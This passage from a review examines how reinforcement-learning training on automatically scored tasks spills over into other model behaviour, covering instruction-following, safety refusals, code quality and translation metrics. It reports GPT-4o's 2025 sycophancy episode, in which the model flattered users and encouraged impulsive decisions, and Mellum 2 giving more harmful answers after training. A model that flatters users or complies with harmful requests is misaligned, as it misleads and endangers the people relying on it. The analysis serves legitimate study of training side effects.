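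Reinforcement learning adjusts answers that the model already writes, so it tends to change the model less than imitation, which trains it towards another model's habits. When asked for a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets, the version trained by reinforcement learning ranked 14 words or word fragments differently from the original model. The version trained by imitation ranked 158 differently, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution. Some of the harm that people attribute to training on mathematics therefore comes from the training method, and a developer could avoid it without changing the mix of tasks.

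The benefit outside reasoning was narrower than the headline result suggests. Huan and colleagues summarised transfer by averaging each test's gain as a percentage of its starting score. On that scale, CoQA's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as 182% and IFEval's rise counts as 1%. CoQA alone accounts for almost nine tenths of the average for the four tests that need little reasoning.

### Law, medicine and finance

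Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They first compared 14 released models, each with the model it was built from, on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose 3.6 points in the fields a model had trained on and fell 1.5 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in code and lost 23 in other fields, while a model trained on mathematics and code gained 30 points in those fields and 46 in others.

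Because the released models had been trained in very different ways, Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects, with 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics raised the code score by 1.7 points. On a group of tests covering law, medicine, finance and fact-checking, the mathematics copy's score fell by 1.9 points and the code copy's by 4.0.

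Hu and colleagues attribute this to different patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and code proceed by definite steps, whereas a legal question may require interpreting a long document and weighing conflicting evidence. But the copy trained on other subjects also lost 3.1 points on those tests, so training outside mathematics and code did not solve the problem by itself. Hu and colleagues conclude that these subjects have too little in common for practice in one to help with another. A small model may also not know enough law or medicine, and rewarding right answers does little to teach it the missing facts.

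Different starting models may explain much of the conflict between these results and those of Huan and colleagues. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had not yet learned a consistent way of answering questions, so almost any reinforcement learning could teach it something useful across tasks. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and it had fewer easy gains left. A developer deciding whether to add another 40,000 mathematics problems to a mature training recipe is closer to the situation Hu and colleagues studied.

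### Instructions attached to a problem

Even when a model keeps its knowledge, it may follow the user's instructions about the form of the answer less reliably. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three constraints to mathematics problems, such as a limit of 500 words or a ban on commas, and used a program to check whether each answer met all of them. They then trained four small Qwen models on mathematics alone.

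The clearest result came from a general model with 7 billion parameters. The number of problems on which it met every constraint fell from 67 of 420 before training to 33 after imitation training, and to 44 after reinforcement learning alone. For the other three models, reinforcement learning lowered the number by only two, four and eight, which could easily be chance. Imitation training again caused at least as large a drop as reinforcement learning in three of the four models, and almost as large a drop in the fourth.

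Length seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on how much it could write:

| | Obeys all constraints | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| Limit of about 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Limit of about 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

A long chain of reasoning puts the user's instruction far from the final answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 followed it on 59% of problems instead of 44%, so the model evidently still had the ability to follow instructions. However, its mathematical accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. A related benchmark, *ReasonIF* (2025), tests whether models apply instructions to the reasoning itself, for example by reasoning in a given language. Even the best open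 model tested complied less than a quarter of the time, but without a comparison before and after training, this result doesn't establish that training caused the problem.

These results are compatible with the steady IFEval score that Huan and colleagues measured, because IFEval mostly contains ordinary requests, whereas Fu and colleagues tested whether models followed constraints while solving hard mathematics problems.

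### How mixing tasks limits the damage

Developers seldom train on one kind of task because doing so can make a model worse at others. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on a single environment "leads to severe regressions on other benchmarks", while training on all 21 together gave stable gains. It gives no figures for the regressions, but the finding is consistent with what Ettinger and colleagues saw when they trained Olmo 3 on IFEval alone.

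In a smaller experiment, reported in *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in various orders. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on a science test, and further training on mathematics reduced that to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and science second gave a science score of 40.8%. Mixing all three subjects gave higher scores than single-subject training in science (40.0%) and logic (95.4%), but a score about two points lower in mathematics.

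Training on a wider variety of problems can help even when the total amount of training stays the same. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 20,000 coding problems of one type with training on 5,000 from each of four coding types. The varied set led to better results on mathematics tests, although neither set covered mathematics, and slightly worse results on first attempts at code.

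Transfer also depends on the subject, and mathematics gains more from training on other subjects than they gain from training on mathematics. In Yang and colleagues' runs, training on any subject raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. Mathematics training raised the logic puzzle score by only 9 points, compared with 77 from training on the puzzles themselves. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a similar pattern across six fields. Mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, improved with training in other fields. The paper also reports that selecting problems by difficulty helped within a field but harmed transfer to others.

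*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes using such differences to give more training to the fields that help the others most. This could make a mix of checkable tasks more useful, but the method can only count benefits to the fields it includes. If nobody measures how the model handles the daughter's question, the method can't distinguish tasks that make the model handle it worse from tasks that help.

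### From mathematics to conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on open-ended behaviour. It separates the effects of the prompts and the scorer, which usually change together. Each run started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without post-training and used 5,000 prompts. The last two columns show results on chat benchmarks, where a language-model judge compares the model's replies with another model's.

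| Prompts and scorer | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training substantially improved conversation, producing about 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and about 70% on Arena-Hard. Judged only by scores before and after training, the transfer looks successful.

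More checkable data is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Another model, General-Reasoner, trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers as the mathematics run but scored about the same on both chat benchmarks. By contrast, training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to reach 34.8% on AlpacaEval. Changing the scorer for the mathematics prompts made little difference, presumably because correct replies to a competition problem differ little in helpfulness.

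Transfer from chat to mathematics was almost complete. The chat run used no answer keys, yet it matched the mathematics run on MATH-500 and was clearly worse only on the hardest competition problems. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports that, in a larger set of tests, reinforcement learning on open-ended application tasks left instruction-following, mathematics and other skills stable or slightly better. If the aim is to train on one kind of task and improve the rest, these results favour open-ended prompts over mathematics. Scoring open-ended responses takes more resources, however, because a reward model depends on many earlier preference judgements.

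The order of training mattered here too. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat model further on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, though its Arena-Hard score held steady. Training on mathematical and conversational prompts together, with one reward model, kept the mathematics gains and most of the conversational ones.

### Unequal attempts, remembered answers and unreadable replies

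Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many reported gains come partly from the test conditions. They accept that the training works but want developers to treat claims about better reasoning as provisional until several common errors are ruled out.

One error is to give the trained model more attempts than the original. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will solve it at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time ($1-0.8^5$), so comparing one attempt before training with five afterwards would show a large gain even if training had done nothing. Differences in prompts and settings can matter nearly as much. When Tu and colleagues retested released models under a common procedure, one model scored 30.9% on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, instead of the published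 46.7%, while some other scores went up. On tests this small, changing the random seed and sampling settings can move the result by three to five points, more than several of the transfer effects above.

Models may also have memorised test problems. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen3-14B-Base, the model that Huan and colleagues trained, still reached the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 0% on the newer AIME 2025. The gain that Huan and colleagues found on AIME 2025, from 9% to 38%, is therefore more convincing than their gain on MATH-500. Memorisation might also explain why training on any subject seems to improve mathematics, since a model that has partly memorised the answers may only need practice in writing them out properly.

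Some starting scores are so low that they can hardly measure knowledge. In Yang and colleagues' training logs, the model began at about 40% on MATH-500 and about 10% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would get 25%. Yin and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 72% on MATH-500 and 43% on a version of GPQA. The model in the logs must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, so much of its apparent transfer may consist of learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

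The same problem can produce false losses. Hu and colleagues cite a finance model whose score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so both scores are far below chance and don't measure medical reasoning. Yin and colleagues guarded against this problem by sorting the mathematics errors. Before training, only 1.8% of answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format, so most of the improvement in that experiment came from better reasoning.

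The size of a measured lead can also depend heavily on which model judges the answers. When Yin and colleagues had a second language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, regrade three of their runs, the chat-trained model still beat the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13.

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such studies:

- Give both models the same number of attempts, show how accuracy changes with that number, and repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds.
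- Report how often each model declines to answer, and compare accuracy on the questions that both attempted.
- If a language model is the judge, grade the same answers again with differently worded instructions.
- Include at least one test that the models show no sign of having memorised.

### Testing behaviour that has no automatic score

This standard would make the existing comparisons fairer but would not change what they measure. The tests of law and medicine have answer keys, programs check the instruction constraints, and language models grade the conversations. Researchers have therefore mostly studied transfer from one automatically scored behaviour to another. A language model that gives higher scores to long, confident replies could rate medical advice as improved when a doctor would think it had got worse.

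A better test would start from a model that has already completed post-training, since that is the kind of model that would be trained on the next batch of mathematics problems. Researchers would train one copy on more mathematics and code, and a second for the same number of steps on medical questions whose answers doctors had graded. A third copy would continue training on the original mix, to show the effect of extra training alone.

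The test questions could be 300 new messages like the daughter's. Some should include enough detail to identify the illness and others should not, so that a model couldn't succeed by always declining to diagnose. Two doctors would grade each reply without knowing which model wrote it. They would judge whether it was right to diagnose or hold back, and whether it named the tests to order next. Including the original model, that makes 2,400 gradings, or 200 hours at five minutes each. A set of 300 questions could reveal a difference of around ten points but would probably miss one of only two or three points.

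Without the copy trained on medical questions for comparison, Yin and colleagues' mathematics run would have looked like proof that conversation improves without being trained directly. If the doctors graded the mathematics copy nearly as highly as the medical copy, training mostly on easily marked tasks would be fairly harmless for this behaviour. If the mathematics copy improved only half as much, patients would lose the other half of the improvement because mathematics is easier to mark.

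## Released models: what improved and what slipped after training on automatic scores

Some developers publish results on the same tests from before and after reinforcement learning. These tables work as natural experiments because one stage of training happened in between, and it may have caused the changes. They cover complete training mixes for models that people use. But without a control group, they can suggest a cause more easily than they can establish one.

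### Mellum 2: better at tools and mathematics, readier to do harm

Kojic and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Mellum 2, an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that reasons first. All the safety examples were in an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. The table gives scores in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Instruct | Thinking |
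|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn tool use (BFCL v3) | 43.1 → 66.3 | 60.5 → 69.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 29.9 → 41.7 | 20.0 → 58.4 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 30.9 → 37.2 | 75.1 → 69.9 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 69.3 → 75.8 | 69.1 → 76.5 |
| Spotting false premises (BS-Bench) | 24.0 → 18.0 | 14.0 → 15.0 |
| Harmful answers (HarmBench, lower is better) | 8.4 → 23.1 | 12.2 → 20.6 |
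| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 78.3 → 81.2 | 90.8 → 89.6 |

Most of the large gains are in skills that had their own prompts in the training mix. The exception is competitive programming, where the Thinking version lost five points even though code made up 22% of its prompts, so having a verifier for a skill does not guarantee that it improves.

The rate of harmful answers on HarmBench nearly tripled in the Instruct version and rose by about two thirds in the Thinking version. HarmBench tests whether a model will help with things like cybercrime and harassment, and the version Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 has 320 prompts. With that many prompts, changes this large are very unlikely to be chance. The Instruct version, which had the larger rise, was also trained for longer, at 500 steps compared with 100.

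Kojic and colleagues attribute the rise to a known tendency of "preference-optimization stages" to relax refusals. This happened with Olmo 3.1 Instruct, whose refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 83.5% to 51.5% when Ettinger and colleagues trained it on preference pairs. But the explanation fits Mellum 2 poorly, because its developers chose verifiers over preference-based rewards for this stage. A simpler explanation is that every prompt had a right answer, so refusing never earned a point. Shi and colleagues' models lost the tendency to say "I don't know" under the same kind of reward. If so, the rise is harmful spillover, and adding some prompts that reward a refusal would test this explanation.

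The Instruct version also answered slightly more harmless requests, which would fit a general shift towards doing whatever the user asks. The Thinking version gave more harmful answers but answered slightly fewer harmless requests, so a greater willingness to answer does not by itself explain its change.

The false-premise result is weaker evidence. BS-Bench rewards a model for objecting when a question assumes something untrue, so, like the daughter's question, it calls for something other than a direct answer. Nearly all the published scores are whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 questions, and on a test that small a six-point fall could easily be chance. The Thinking version hardly changed. Both versions were already far behind the Qwen3.5 models, which scored between 57% and 70%, so most of the weakness predates reinforcement learning. Kojic and colleagues think their fine-tuning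 and reinforcement learning both favour compliance, and leave the problem for future versions.

Kojic and colleagues dealt with another side effect straight away. In an early run, the Instruct version had begun to reason aloud in its answers, with long strings of "But wait" and "Wait, let me check". A program can count such words, so the researchers reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of them. Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained an average of 0.6 such words with the penalty and 7.3 without it.

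The two side effects differ in how easy they are to score, and the developers fixed the easier one to score during the project. They may also have cared more about it, since a wordy Instruct model is slow and expensive to run. The penalty could have made false premises harder to catch, because "wait" and "actually" are words people use when they object. That is only a guess, but comparing the runs with and without the penalty on BS-Bench would test it.

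### Olmo 3.1: more training on the same prompts

The Olmo 3 developers produced a cleaner comparison, partly by accident. They released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run with the same prompts and scorers to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. At 128 prompts per step, the first release had trained on about 96,000 prompts and the second on about 294,000, nearly three passes through the dataset.

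| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | 750 steps of RL | 2,300 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New checkable constraints (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Chat, judged by a model (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
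| Average of six safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Between the two releases, the IFBench score rose by 20 points and the AlpacaEval score fell by five. The AlpacaEval drop is well beyond the usual variation between repeated runs, which has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Reinforcement learning undid everything that preference tuning had gained on AlpacaEval, even though a language-model judge scored responses to a fifth of the training prompts.

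It is less clear that users lost anything. Ettinger and colleagues write, half-jokingly, that they do not love the style of models that score high on AlpacaEval but are "incentivized to maximize the benchmark" because of the attention it brings. If the benchmark overvalues bold text and lists, a lower score might come with better answers. The smaller 7-billion-parameter Think model gained slightly on AlpacaEval during reinforcement learning (50.6 to 52.1), so this kind of training does not always lower the score.

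The safety result is the opposite of Mellum 2's. Between the two Olmo releases, refusals of disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. On DoAnythingNow, in which the prompt tells the model to behave as if it had no rules, refusals rose from 20.2% to 54.7%. Some of this came from general caution. WildJailbreak includes 250 harmless requests worded to look suspicious, and the model went from refusing about one of them to refusing about 19. But refusals rose by 46 points on the harmful requests and only seven points on the harmless ones, so the model did become better at distinguishing them.

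A high average on safety tests may not show whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses nearly everything. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Ettinger and colleagues tested for comparison, has a safety average of 88.5, higher than Olmo 3.1's, but it answered only 5.7% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak.

The Bias Benchmark for QA, another safety test, includes questions that omit the information needed to answer them. A model should reply "unknown" rather than rely on a stereotype. Between the two Olmo releases, the score for stereotyped answers to these questions worsened from 9.2 to 12.3, even though the model became much better at refusing dangerous requests. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, reinforcement learning improved the same score from 8.4 to 6.5, so the training mix does not reliably make stereotyping worse.

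### Where Olmo's safety gain could have come from

Olmo's reinforcement-learning mix had no safety dataset, and its verifiers don't check whether an answer is harmful, so the general chat prompts are the most likely source.

The third of the chat prompts that came from Tülu 3 may include safety prompts, since Ettinger and colleagues also took the safety examples for fine-tuning from that collection. They mention removing mathematics and code from the chat data, but they don't mention removing safety prompts. If some of the reference answers were refusals, the judge would have rewarded refusing, and training would have repeated those prompts on each pass through the dataset.

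Another possible cause is the judge's scoring of WildChat conversations without a reference answer. The judge's instructions do not mention safety, but its own safety training may lead it to give harmful replies low marks. A third possibility is that better reasoning helps a model recognise disguised harmful requests. However, Mellum 2's Thinking version became much better at mathematics and also gave more harmful answers, so better reasoning is probably not enough to make a model safer.

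The amount of training is consistent with all three explanations. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points on the safety average after training on about 90,000 prompts, and the larger model had gained 3.5 after 96,000. Most of the larger model's improvement came later in its longer run. Ettinger and colleagues published the dataset, so anyone could search it for reference answers that are refusals, remove the matching prompts and repeat the run. If the gain disappeared, a small number of safety prompts in a general dataset would have protected a behaviour that the developers did not deliberately train at this stage.

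### Comparing one report with another

Olmo's training included judged chat prompts and Mellum 2's did not, but the models also differ in size, starting data and purpose, so the prompts may not explain why Olmo became safer and Mellum 2 less safe. The penalty that developers sometimes use to keep a model close to its starting point can't explain the difference, because both teams dropped it.

Reports also run the same test differently. Kojic and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model on HarmBench and found that 48.7% of its answers were harmful. Ettinger and colleagues report a safety score of 75.4% for the same model and benchmark, or about 25% harmful. Kojic and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge and always took the model's most probable next word. Ettinger and colleagues used a specialised classifier as the judge and sampled with some randomness, because they had found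 that reasoning models break down with too little of it. The gap of 24 points between the two results is larger than either of Mellum 2's rises, so scores are only safe to compare within a single report.

No report compares its model with a copy trained for the same number of steps on other tasks, so we cannot tell whether Mellum 2 lost the effects of its safety training because of the verifiers or because any long stage of training without safety data would have done the same. For Olmo 3.1, we know that more of the same training caused the changes, but not which prompts in the mix caused them.

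Developers also choose which tests to publish. To their credit, Kojic and colleagues published results that make their model look worse, including those on HarmBench, which they could have left out. Their table for the Thinking version has one coding test, compared with three for the Instruct version, so readers cannot check whether the fall on LiveCodeBench extends to other kinds of programming. Published tables probably understate losses overall, because developers have more reason to report gains and cannot report losses in things they did not test.

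### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with newer data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the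 main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the daughter could receive a frank "I cannot tell from this" or a soothing reply that names a mild illness. The main signal scores them 0.7 and 0.5, while users' feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If feedback has a weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the frank reply gets a combined score of $0.7-0.2w$ and the soothing one gets $0.5+0.3w$. Training favours the soothing reply when $w$ exceeds 0.4. If three changes each added 0.15 to $w$, any one or two of them would leave the frank reply ahead, but all three would bring $w$ to 0.45 and put the soothing reply ahead.

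A thumbs-up is a human judgement rather than a program's, but users give them for free and in enormous numbers, so they are as cheap to use as a verifier. They record how someone feels immediately after reading a reply. The daughter might well approve of a reassuring diagnosis and only learn weeks later that it was wrong. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

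Before release, the update generally scored well on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This test is the closest thing to a control group in any of these records, but it was misleading because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had also trained the model to win.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The release process included no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned their work into a test that could stop a release. OpenAI used its existing tests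 for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and did not use them to block releases either. It released the model because it gave the good metrics more weight than its testers' impressions.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which had none until after the public noticed the problem. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. OpenAI made these commitments within a week of the rollback, and it gave no figures that would let outsiders check how sycophantic the model had been or how much each change had contributed. Still, this is a first-hand account of a developer overriding a judgement it could not quantify because all its measurements looked fine.

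### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers want

Automated tests can also mislead about programming, the skill developers have trained most heavily with verifiers. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has twice compared test results with the judgement of people reading the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Experienced developers had needed 20 minutes to four hours for each task. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged none fit to add to the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person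 would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

The sample was tiny, and METR's own researchers did the reviewing. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, which smaller ones might not apply.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study that fixed several of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks scored by automated tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 submissions by five models, covering 95 of the tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. METR also included 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, to check how consistent such decisions are. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate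 by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected submissions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem. METR also used the scores to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, though METR considers these estimates less stable than the main result.

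The 24-point gap directly measures proxy error, but it does not show that training on tests made the code worse in other ways. To show that, METR would have needed to compare each model before and after reinforcement learning. If such training crowded out other aspects of quality, one might expect the gap to widen as newer models trained on more tests. METR did find that maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when it counted only the best model at each date.

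Some of the evidence points the other way. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not measure. Anthropic may have trained for quality by some other method, or quality may have improved along with general skill. METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the rejected submissions, and points out that the models had a single attempt, while human programmers can normally revise their work after a review. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be quite different in size for current models.

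Benchmark builders have since tried to score what the maintainers were looking for. FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, grades each submission with hidden tests and a list of criteria written by a project's maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission that fails any essential criterion scores zero, however many tests it passes. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the benchmark has 81% fewer false passes than an earlier one, SWE-Bench Pro, and that each task took about 40 hours of work. At that rate, the 150 tasks in version 1.1 would have taken 6,000 hours, roughly three years of full-time work for one person.

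## Language-technology research: how well automatic metrics track human judgement

METR compared automatic scores with human decisions on a few hundred pieces of code. Translation researchers have made the same kind of comparison every year since 2007, in a contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). People rate the translations, programs score them, and the organisers measure how closely the ratings and scores agree, which is known as metric correlation. The field also has two decades of experience with what happens to this correlation once developers start optimising for the score.

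### Counting matching words

The best-known translation metric is BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation written by a person.

Suppose the reference is "The doctor cannot tell which illness it is" and a system writes "The doctor can tell which illness it is". Seven of the system's eight words appear in the reference. So do five of its seven pairs of neighbouring words, three of its six triples and two of its five runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares:

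$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.59$$

Papers usually multiply this score by 100, which would make it 59 points. The metric also penalises translations shorter than the reference, since a system could otherwise score well by producing only the words most likely to be correct. Here the lengths are equal, so the penalty doesn't apply.

The system's sentence means the opposite of the reference. "The doctor does not know which illness it is" has the right meaning but scores only 0.35, because fewer of its phrases match. In practice, BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set before taking the mean, so errors like this partly cancel out.

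ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. The sentence with the wrong meaning contains seven of the reference's eight words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.88. The correct sentence contains six and scores 0.75.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed how little BLEU constrains word order. One real translation had 18 words and punctuation marks, with 10 adjacent pairs that matched a reference translation. Cutting it between the pairs that don't match leaves eight pieces, which can be put in any of 40,320 orders without lowering the score. One order begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". Translations closer to the reference have fewer such variants.

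### Why BLEU spread, and why it stayed

Once someone has written the reference translations, BLEU costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. Human rating is too slow for a developer who tries several changes a day. The timings in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, imply that raters spent about 178 hours on the English-to-Japanese translations alone, and about 2,100 hours on 14 language pairs.

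*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used no other metric or human rating to assess overall quality. In 2019 and 2020, that share rose to 82.1%. Over the same decade, researchers presented at least 108 new metrics as better than BLEU. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the field's main conferences.

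Cost explains why researchers used BLEU instead of human raters, but not why they kept using it over chrF, which is just as cheap and agrees better with human judgement. chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words. Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers wanted to compare their results with older papers and felt they knew what a BLEU point meant. Reviewers also expected BLEU. In 2017, one wrote of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a different metric without it.

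Comparisons with older papers were often unsound. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier work instead of rerunning the systems. Yet BLEU scores depend on how a program splits text into words and handles capitals and punctuation. Marie and colleagues scored one set of Japanese-to-English translations in several common ways and got BLEU scores from 25.5 to 27.8. On the same test, another system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than this one, which most papers would have treated as a clear win. But that system scored lower on both chrF and human evaluation.

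A widely used metric can also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed to work on using grammar and on choosing between a word's meanings that had looked unpromising because it did not raise BLEU scores. They thought some of this work was worth re-evaluating with human raters. Neglecting work for this reason would be a form of task selection, although they did not show that any of the neglected ideas worked.

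### Correlation depends on which systems are compared

Suppose that a metric equals true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the quality of the systems varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation between metric and quality is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

The table applies this to comparisons between two systems, assuming normally distributed quality and noise. The last column gives the average true difference in quality between the systems as a share of the difference in their scores.

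| Spread of quality ($\sigma$) | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly | Share of a lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 65% | 20% |

The metric is equally noisy in every row, and only the range of systems differs. Developers mostly make comparisons like those near the bottom of the table, where the systems are close in quality. They compare this week's version with last week's, and reinforcement learning compares eight or sixteen answers from one model to the same prompt. A correlation measured across very good and very bad systems is a poor guide to how accurate the metric will be in either case.

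Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that a few outlier systems had inflated some metrics' correlations with human ratings in the WMT results for 2019. Across 11 systems that translated English into Kazakh, BLEU's correlation was 0.85, but it fell to 0.58 without two systems whose human ratings were far from the rest. The most extreme case was YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference translation. For English to German, removing two outliers out of 22 systems reduced its correlation from 0.92 to about zero.

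Correlations over a few similar systems are also very unstable. For German-to-English translation, BLEU scores correlated perfectly with human ratings across the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation across the top four was −1.

Mathur and colleagues then looked at pairs of systems, which is how researchers normally use a metric. Most papers of the time reported gains of one or two BLEU points, and raters confirmed a gain of that size only about half the time. Even when the gap was three to five points, the two systems were of similar quality in about a quarter of the pairs. Raters also found one system better in half of the pairs that BLEU could not separate.

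More recent results are similar. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) estimated that a BLEU difference of 0.87 points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, meaning that it would probably hold for a different set of test sentences. The difference has to be 3.0 points for there to be an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly.

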